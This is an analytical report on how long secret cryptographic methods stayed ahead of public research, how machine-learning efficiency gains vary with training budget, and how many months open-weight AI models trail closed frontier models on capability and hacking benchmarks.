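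The certificate dated from February 2010, so the variant was at least two years old when Stevens identified it. However, its owners may not have been able to do anything that public researchers couldn't. In December 2008, Stevens and colleagues had forged a certificate with a published attack of the same kind, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. Flame is better evidence that a secret group had first-rate cryptographers than that the group was ahead of public research.

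### How long each secret lasted

The table counts each lag from the earliest date that a document or a participant supports.

| Method | Known in secret | Public | Lag | What ended the lead | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea | January 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Rediscovery | Declassified 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | Rediscovery | Declassified 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years | Rediscovery | Declassified 1997 |
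| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | August 1990 | 16 years | Rediscovery | Coppersmith, privately by 1993, in print 1994 |
| Flaw in SHA | By July 1994 | August 1998 | 4 years | Rediscovery | Flaw announced 1994, unexplained |
| Flame's MD5 variant | By February 2010 | June 2012 | At least 2.3 years | Use in the field | None |

Declassification did not end any of these leads. GCHQ released its papers twenty years after outsiders had caught up, and only historians learned anything new from them.

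The later lags are shorter than the sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis, and there were many more outside researchers by then. George recalled that in 1972 the NSA basically had a monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise. But six lags are too few to show that more researchers mean shorter leads. GCHQ's leads were just as short in the 1970s, when hardly anyone outside government worked on codes. The NSA had also shown outsiders where to look in SHA, and Flame's owners exposed their method by using it.

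### The secrets nobody can count

This sample is biased because it includes only secrets that came out. Suppose half of all secret methods last five years and the other half last fifty. A historian looking back after thirty years would find only the first half and conclude that secrets last five years. Official practice makes the bias worse because, as Ellis explains, cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only once keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. Very short leads are probably missing too, since an agency that was six months ahead has little reason to mention it.

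There are hints of what the sample leaves out. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew, he refused to answer. A later attack, linear cryptanalysis, works somewhat better against DES, and as far as Coppersmith remembers, IBM's rules did not include the one that would have guarded against it best. *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* (Dillinger, 2015) quotes Dave Howe's speculation that the NSA also knew about this attack and left DES exposed because it believed nobody else knew of it. There is no evidence for this, but we wouldn't expect any if the secret had been kept well.

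The table also covers only secrets about methods. A skilled enough outsider can rediscover a method from public knowledge, but can't work out by reasoning alone that an agency has broken a particular key. Britain hid its wartime reading of German Enigma messages until the 1970s. A government that had factored a 1024-bit key with the well-known number field sieve might hide that for decades if it used the result carefully. An AI company that sells a model but hides its training method has a harder secret to keep, because rivals can at least see what is possible.

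### Whether open research outruns secret research

The GCHQ story supports the view that openness wins in the long run. Within a few years of 1976, outsiders added digital signatures and a family of codes based on the "knapsack" problem. Ellis says nobody inside GCHQ had anticipated these, though the knapsack codes turned out to be weak. George also said that the NSA benefited greatly from outside work on DES and had underestimated how the internet would bring outside researchers together.

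Information flows mostly from the public to intelligence agencies. An agency can read every public paper and add its own unpublished work, so it should never know less than the public does. Hellman told the *New York Times* that he, Diffie and Ralph Merkle had been "working in a vacuum", and that access to thirty years of classified literature would have been a real advantage. Biham and Shamir had to reinvent what IBM had known for sixteen years, while the NSA could read their paper as soon as it appeared.

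This reply is convincing about what agencies knew but less so about how they used it. Secrecy also keeps people within an organisation from knowing about each other's work. George was on one of the NSA teams that evaluated DES, and more than thirty years later he was amazed to find how many people had worked on other such teams. Public researchers can therefore be quicker to turn an idea into something useful, even when an agency had the idea first.

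GCHQ has sometimes chosen to publish its methods. In 1998 Cocks found a way to use a person's identity, such as a name, as a public key, an idea Shamir had proposed in 1984. His method appeared in 2001, the same year Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a different solution, so keeping it secret any longer would have protected very little.

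## How much of machine learning's efficiency gain reaches small budgets

Training methods improve in many small steps, so researchers have to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen across the field. The usual picture comes from two estimates. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, a halving time of a little over 15 months. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. Their uncertainty interval runs from 5 to 14 months in one version of the paper and from 2 to 22 months in another.

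Both numbers are averages over a period in which the leaders' training runs grew enormously. An actor far from the frontier needs to know the efficiency gain for a run of its own size, and experiments with small models mostly find slower gains.

### How old models yield a rate

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that such lines are often based on only a few models and can give absurd results, in one case a 30,000-fold gain per year.

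Ho's 2024 paper instead fitted a formula to hundreds of past models. It takes a scaling law, in which loss falls as models get more parameters and more text, and adds a term for the date:

*L* = *E* + (*A* / *N*^*α*) × e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B* / *D*^*β*) × e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

Here *E* is the loss that no model can remove, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text and *Y* the year. The two exponential factors shrink the rest of the loss every year, even if *N* and *D* stay the same. The values of *a* and *b* that best fit the record show how much smaller a later run could be and still reach the same loss.

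The formula assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same percentage of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

Ho's best guess is now that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, which older estimates mostly leave out. But at that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that.

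### Taking a small transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the gain. They took a small transformer of current design and changed one component at a time, a procedure called ablation. The components included the activation function, the way the network marks word order, the normalisation of its internal values and the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the weights. They measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss on text outside the training set.

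Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules hardly mattered. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM with the transformer, predicts that a modern model should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, it needed only 7.9 times less. Some of the changes probably fix the same problem, so combining them adds little. Multiplying gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total, here by almost a factor of three.

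Other studies suggest further gains from improvements the experiments did not cover: up to 3-fold from better data, about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and about 2-fold from *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Including these raises the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for roughly the same period.

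### Gains that grow with the run

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained whole families of models of increasing size, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the transformer's remaining loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. To match the loss of a transformer that used *C* operations, an LSTM needs compute that grows as *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39. The transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, therefore grows as *C*^0.39. It increases by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in *C*, so a follower with a hundredth of a leader's compute gets about a sixth of the leader's advantage from using a transformer.

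The later refinements to the transformer, by contrast, save a small and roughly constant factor at any size. A transformer with four of its post-2017 components reverted had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern transformer's.

The only other scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from correcting how developers split extra compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of it for larger models. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. By the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, the correction improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 for a run of 10^18 FLOP but 3.7 for one of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the older advice, and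 for many models nobody knows whether they did.

Combining the parts gives very different totals for different budgets. The table adds a value for 10^18 FLOP from *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a later post by one of the paper's co-authors, and converts all totals to yearly rates over eleven years.

| Size of training run | Gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
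| 10^16 FLOP | about 20 | 31% | 31 months |
| 10^18 FLOP | 155 | 58% | 18 months |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 | 109% | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues' past models | 22,000 | 148% | 9 months |

(The last row differs a little from the published eight months because halving every eight months for eleven years would give more than 22,000.)

Under Moore's law, hardware improves about 32-fold in ten years. Algorithms contributed less than that at the smallest size but far more at 2023 budgets. The move to the transformer, a 352-fold gain, and the corrected recipe together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

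The top row is too pessimistic for most real followers, however, because a run of 10^16 FLOP takes one H100 chip about five seconds at its rated speed. A budget of $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP, and interpolating between the second and third rows gives a gain of about 700-fold at that size, or 1.8-fold a year. The third row understates what leaders gained, since Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, used about sixty times as much compute as the trend value.

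### Progress compared with what

Gains that grow with compute also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary transformer it is always twofold, which is a growth rate of zero.

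The second comparison applies to a follower that already trains ordinary transformers. It can get a one-time saving of a factor of two by switching to mixture of experts. The 63% a year describes how much worse off it would be if it still used LSTMs, and the figure rises only because the compute in the example rises. For this reason, forecasts that apply a historical rate of algorithmic progress to a group with fixed compute can be badly wrong.

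The largest totals are also the least certain. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, and extrapolating from them to 2023 budgets spans about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the estimate of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to about 35,900. Ho, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, called this kind of extrapolation heroic. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The paper also includes no experiments on data.

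This matters less for small budgets than it might seem, because the modest gains at 10^16 FLOP come from direct measurement, while the enormous gains at the frontier come from extrapolation.

### A contest with public entries

Since 2024, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, to a fixed loss on a fixed set of text. Every record comes with its code, training curve and time, so anyone who can rent eight of these chips can use the improvement as soon as the record is published.

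From this record, the *dark energy* post estimates that the arithmetic needed has fallen about 30-fold since 2019, or 1.61-fold a year. The paper's figure at 10^18 FLOP is 1.58-fold a year, which the post's author calls "suspiciously close". But for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the paper's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun gives 6.77-fold. Some contest tricks work only at one model size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some will probably not scale.

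Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from model design between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.24-fold a year, which is closer to the lower figure. This gain hardly overlapped with the 12-fold gain they found from data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from different design changes overlapped. Multiplying the design and data gains is therefore reasonable and gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

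The data gain would probably be smaller for a big run, because Patel and Han suspect that a large model can learn from almost any text and needs less careful filtering. If so, better data favours followers, at least while somebody keeps publishing good datasets. The *dark energy* post is more cautious about data. It attributes a factor of two to four to the quality of newer text and much of the remaining gain to using text better, for instance by training on each page once instead of ten times. Anyone with the dataset can get both kinds of gain.

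Hardware can affect the price of a finished model more than algorithmic efficiency does. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy replicated the full-size GPT-2 for $672, compared with an original cost of roughly $50,000 by the post's estimate. The post attributes about tenfold of that drop to cheaper computing, threefold to doing less arithmetic, and the remaining factor of about two to keeping the chips busier. Any of these estimates could be off by a factor of a few.

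### Methods that small runs can't test

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides new methods into those that help at any scale and those that mainly help with large amounts of compute, and tests some of each on small GPT-style models. Three of the any-scale methods (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a transformer's central operation) together gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues count FlashAttention as saving time rather than arithmetic, so part of the 3.5 would not appear in their totals. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

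Sanderson and colleagues took their figures for the transformer itself from the original 2017 paper on machine translation. For English to German, the best rival system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did slightly better with 3.3 × 10^18, less than a twentieth as much. For English to French, a larger transformer performed about as well as the best rival and used roughly a fiftieth of the training compute.

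A follower who can only run small experiments has trouble recognising which new ideas will matter. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson, who worked on the study, guesses that methods whose value shows only in larger models account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

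Near followers are much better placed than distant ones to gain from more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, while Meta needed 30.8 million on the better H100 for Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well or worse. DeepSeek's most valuable methods need large training runs, so a university department could read the same papers and have no run large enough to benefit.

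Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, disputes that discovery needs large runs. He argues that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer teams now do frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders ever have.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also describes how to remove the effect of a larger budget from a measured efficiency gain, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The company reports a gain of about three. It should instead train a model using the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods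 need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at the 2025 budget is 2.5.

Davidson concludes that the bias is slight when companies compare models a few months apart, but a distant follower's training runs are at most a hundredth of the size. A company would have to repeat the test at 10^23 FLOP to produce a figure relevant to such a follower, and none has published one.

### What 809 models show

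Experiments leave out most of what developers do in practice. Mertens and colleagues, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took the opposite approach and analysed 809 real models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used the regression

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

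where *y* is the score after correction for guessing, *C* the training compute, *δ* the effect of the release period, *ν* that of the developer, and *ε* whatever remains for the individual model. Any effect can be turned into an equivalent amount of compute by dividing it by *β* and raising ten to that power. The last period's effect is 0.692 and *β* is 0.789, so the shared gain since the first period is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, counted from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last.

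At the frontier, scale accounts for 80–90% of performance in this analysis. The best score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, while estimated compute rose 5,000-fold. The score's rise was about 2.5 on the regression's log-odds scale. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change from Meta to OpenAI 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside guess, but scale is still the dominant factor when models with such guesses are excluded.

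Efficiency matters more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to this drop. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell close to 8,000-fold.

The shared 7.5-fold gain is uncertain evidence that small budgets benefit. The middle period's effect is 0.702, slightly larger than the last period's, so the whole gain came early in the sample, with none after mid-2024. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression separately on the major developers' 61 larger and 61 smaller models. The same conversion gives a gain of about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones, and the smaller models' gain is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. These estimates are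 rough because each half has so few models, but they fit the idea that large runs gain more.

### What a company's advantage may contain

The company effects are hard to interpret. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 60 times as much from each unit of compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Applying the conversion gives about ten for OpenAI and nine for Anthropic, with errors so large that neither differs clearly from one. These rankings don't seem to reflect which companies have the best secret training methods.

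One likely explanation is help from other models. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the things a company effect can include. Ho cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data (text written by other models) can achieve. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down one of its larger models and training what was left to imitate the original. The regression counts only the 10^21.4 FLOP of the last step, although training the larger model had already taken much more. Part of the 50-fold saving therefore reflects compute used by someone else or in an earlier project.

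Training on questions like those in a test can also make a model appear more efficient, and a regression on scores can't distinguish this from a better algorithm. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the shared gain rises from 7.5 to 11, and the efficiency gap between a company's better and worse models (the 90th and 10th percentiles) rises from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics.

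The sample adds to the difficulty because 770 of its entries are versions of just 211 base models, and each version is counted with the compute of its base. A hobbyist who adjusted a released model therefore appears to have spent millions of dollars. If many such versions scored badly, they lowered the baseline for small developers and made the large companies look better than they are.

### Progress that leaders keep private

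Public models and recipes can't show how efficient the leaders' newest methods are. The best evidence so far is OpenAI's loss record, which Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026. It covers 13 models, and the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain calculated begins in February 2026. They left one further unreleased model out of their fit, and its loss is lower still. Pachocki wrote that publishing gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

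OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, so the record can't show how much of the acceleration comes from better algorithms or data, the parts that a follower could learn. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came well before 2026, so it would distort the earlier part of the record more than the acceleration.

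Two broad indices of AI capability show no such break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at the evaluation organisation METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model might predict text much better without improving as much when it reasons at length.

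Other companies reveal less. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes it has methods that others lack and could use, though outsiders cannot check how large the advantage is.

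Loss also doesn't reflect gains from the training that comes afterwards. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of recent progress among these models comes from work that the controlled experiments don't measure, although Ho's tenfold guess allows for it. This doesn't show whether small groups can copy that work more cheaply than the rest, and Ivanov is unsure that the result holds for closed models.

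### What a small budget can count on

The estimates in the table differ by more than their error bars because each one measures a different kind of saving at a different size of run.

| Estimate | What it covers | Size of run | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | model design | 10^19 FLOP | 1.24-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | model design and recipe | 10^18 FLOP | 1.6-fold |
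| NanoGPT speedrun, 2019–2026 | model design, fixed data | about GPT-2 small | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | model design and data | 10^19 FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | model design and recipe | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2022–2025 | shared progress | all sizes | about 3.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2023–2025 | smallest model that scores 15% | 10^23.1 falling to 10^21.4 FLOP | about 6-fold or more |

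The controlled experiments agree fairly well that someone training a small model from scratch gains between 1.2-fold and 1.9-fold a year, and that the upper figure requires good public data. This is well below the 2.8-fold usually assumed. At 2.8-fold, with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, the simple catch-up formula gave 3.4 years for a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute to reach the leader's present level. If algorithms and data improve 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year instead, the formula gives 4.7 to 5.7 years.

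The regression on real models seems to contradict this, because small models there improved much faster. I think most of the conflict arises because the two methods count compute differently. The experiments count everything a model needs except the work of assembling its data, while the regression leaves out the compute used for any stronger model that supplied the training text, the weights or the answers to imitate. At sixfold a year the same follower would need only a little over two years, but that rate is available only to those with access to a stronger model's outputs or weights. Training aimed at the test would also explain some of the difference, in which case the faster rate overstates the real gain.

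## How many months followers' AI models trail the leaders'

Yearly savings in training compute show when a follower could afford to match a result, but not when anyone did. To measure the actual lag, researchers compare release dates. Nearly all the measured lags are between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which companies run on their own computers and sell access to. Outsiders can test both kinds.

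### How to compute a lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag as

gap = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the day an open-weight model with score *S* came out, and *T* is the first day any closed model scored *S* or more.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the same rule to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

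The measured lag depends on the dates used. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. On 3 December Raschka counted 93 days, because no open-weight model had done better in the meantime. The 93-day figure is the age of the newest capability anyone can download.

The choice of test matters more. At least four lags have been published for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Two come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the model's hacking skills with those of earlier closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues timed how long it took to overtake a leading model on programming, research and office tasks.

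| Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Programming, research and office tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

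The six-month figure may overstate the lag, because GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.2 and could have matched something newer.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. In May 2026, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as matching an earlier leader unless the leader was statistically significantly better, which gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher gave six months. As Epoch describes its rule, the lag is also counted from the last day when the leader was not significantly better, which can be well after the leader first reached the score.

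These calculations cover only levels that some open-weight model has reached. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to match it.

### What the measurements found

Epoch AI bases its general estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Its page *Open-weight models* also lists narrower results, including one on hacking, which Barry explains in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. In September 2026, the software organisation Mozilla published an estimate for Chinese models as a group, which Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An independent analysis from 2026 covers 17 tests, eight of which use questions that are not publicly available.

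| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general index, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Independent analysis | 2026 | nine public tests | 4–6 |
| Independent analysis | 2026 | eight private tests | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | general index, best open-weight model | 3.4 |
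| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | 4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general index, best Chinese open-weight model | 3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general index, best American open-weight model | 6 |

The rise in Epoch's average from 3.5 to four months is weak evidence that the gap grew, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates and the earlier one had a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap also varies widely over time. On Epoch's index, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model when it came out in July 2024, and the gap reopened only when OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind at its release, because he does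 not treat close scores as equal.

Chinese models as a group trail by nearly the same amount as open-weight models, because Chinese companies have made most of the best open-weight models. The independent analysis found much the same gap when it counted only Chinese models, at least for the period since Llama 3.1. Before that, Chinese models were notably further behind. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which came out 175 days after the closed model it matched.

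AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and with simulated computer networks that models had to attack from start to finish. The short tasks ranged in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, and each model had five attempts at each. The network that AISI describes in most detail requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer lag on the simulated networks weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and a model can get stuck either from lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

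Barry's lag of 6–7 months is longer than AISI's at least partly because of the date to which it is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting from those releases to October gives roughly six to seven months, but GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. Counting to that day gives a lag of about four to five and a half months.

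Anthropic's estimate is close to that. In April 2026 it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attack programs without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. GLM-5.3 still scored five points lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so a follower can gain a capability before matching the leader at it.

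The newest hacking result suggests that followers also kept up through an unusually large jump in capability. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, compares the two models on three new, better-defended networks. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

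A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, yet significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Why private tests show longer lags

The independent analysis found lags about twice as long on private tests as on public ones. It divided each test into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones 4.3 months later. The 17 tests gave about 110 such intervals.

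The obvious explanation is that makers of open-weight models prepare more heavily for public tests. They may train on similar tasks, choose whichever version scores best, or fail to remove test questions from their training text. Epoch AI suggests this explanation too and warns that its own estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

The difference may be smaller than it looks, though. People who run private tests often send the questions to outside companies that host Chinese models and promise not to keep the data. If a host has set up the model badly, the score falls. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, and models from closed companies may have encountered questions from another private test, ARC-AGI. Either could have raised closed models' scores early and made the lag look longer. The analysis also left out thresholds where nobody had tested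 an important model. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the decisions about which thresholds to leave out, and the analysts overruled it in several cases.

Tests on practical work give some support to the longer lags. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as making graphics and building data tools. Closed models did well on the clearly defined tasks, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with those. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, may beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it, which the weights alone do not include.

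Developers also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 tests in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Someone who cited only one of those 12 could report that Moonshot was ahead of Anthropic.

### Saturated tests and the direction of the trend

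Followers' scores also converge with leaders' once a test becomes too easy, so Cloutier and colleagues split the history of language models into three eras and used different tests for each. The tests are school mathematics and simple programming for the era until 2024, hard reasoning problems for the next, and long tasks on a computer for the era since 2025.

Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap as moving in cycles. A leader finds a new way to improve, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next discovery. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the second era in September 2024, and an updated version of R1 caught up with it after 8.5 months. In the third era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that each era's catch-up takes half as long as the last, but their own figures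 for the last two eras show a smaller fall, of 44% if the third-era leader is Claude Opus 4.5 and 29% if it is GPT-5.2.

Leaders also released new models faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together averaged one every 120 days in the second era and one every 51 days in the third. So although the lag shortened in months, it grew when measured in releases, from a little over two in the second era to about three or three and a half in the third.

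Other measurements disagree even about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. On the index that yaroslavvb uses, it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. The independent analysis found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

Some of this conflict comes from applying today's tests to old models. The index contains only tests that are hard now, so models from 2023 score near the bottom and their order is partly chance. It matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, whereas Cloutier and colleagues, using the tests of the time, found V3 about level with GPT-4o, released only seven months earlier. If the index overstates the early lags, it also overstates the later fall. It is unclear whether the lag has been shrinking since early 2025, though AISI's series on hacking, which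 used the same tasks throughout, shows a fall from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026.

### Models that leaders have not released

Every figure so far measures the lag from when a leader showed its model to outsiders, but the leader had the capability earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the related Mythos model in mid-February 2026.

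Followers also wait between training a model and releasing it, so the correction is the difference between the two delays:

lag from the end of training = lag from release + leader's delay − follower's delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is 64 days, but if Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for 114 days and Moonshot had held back Kimi for 30, the lag between the two companies' abilities would be 148 days, or nearly five months. Both delays are hypothetical because neither company has published the real ones, but adjusting for such delays can more than double a short lag.

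A limited release raises the same problem. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and everyone else on 13 October. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so he measures the lag from the later date. Nobody can say when an open-weight model will match the unreleased model in OpenAI's loss record.

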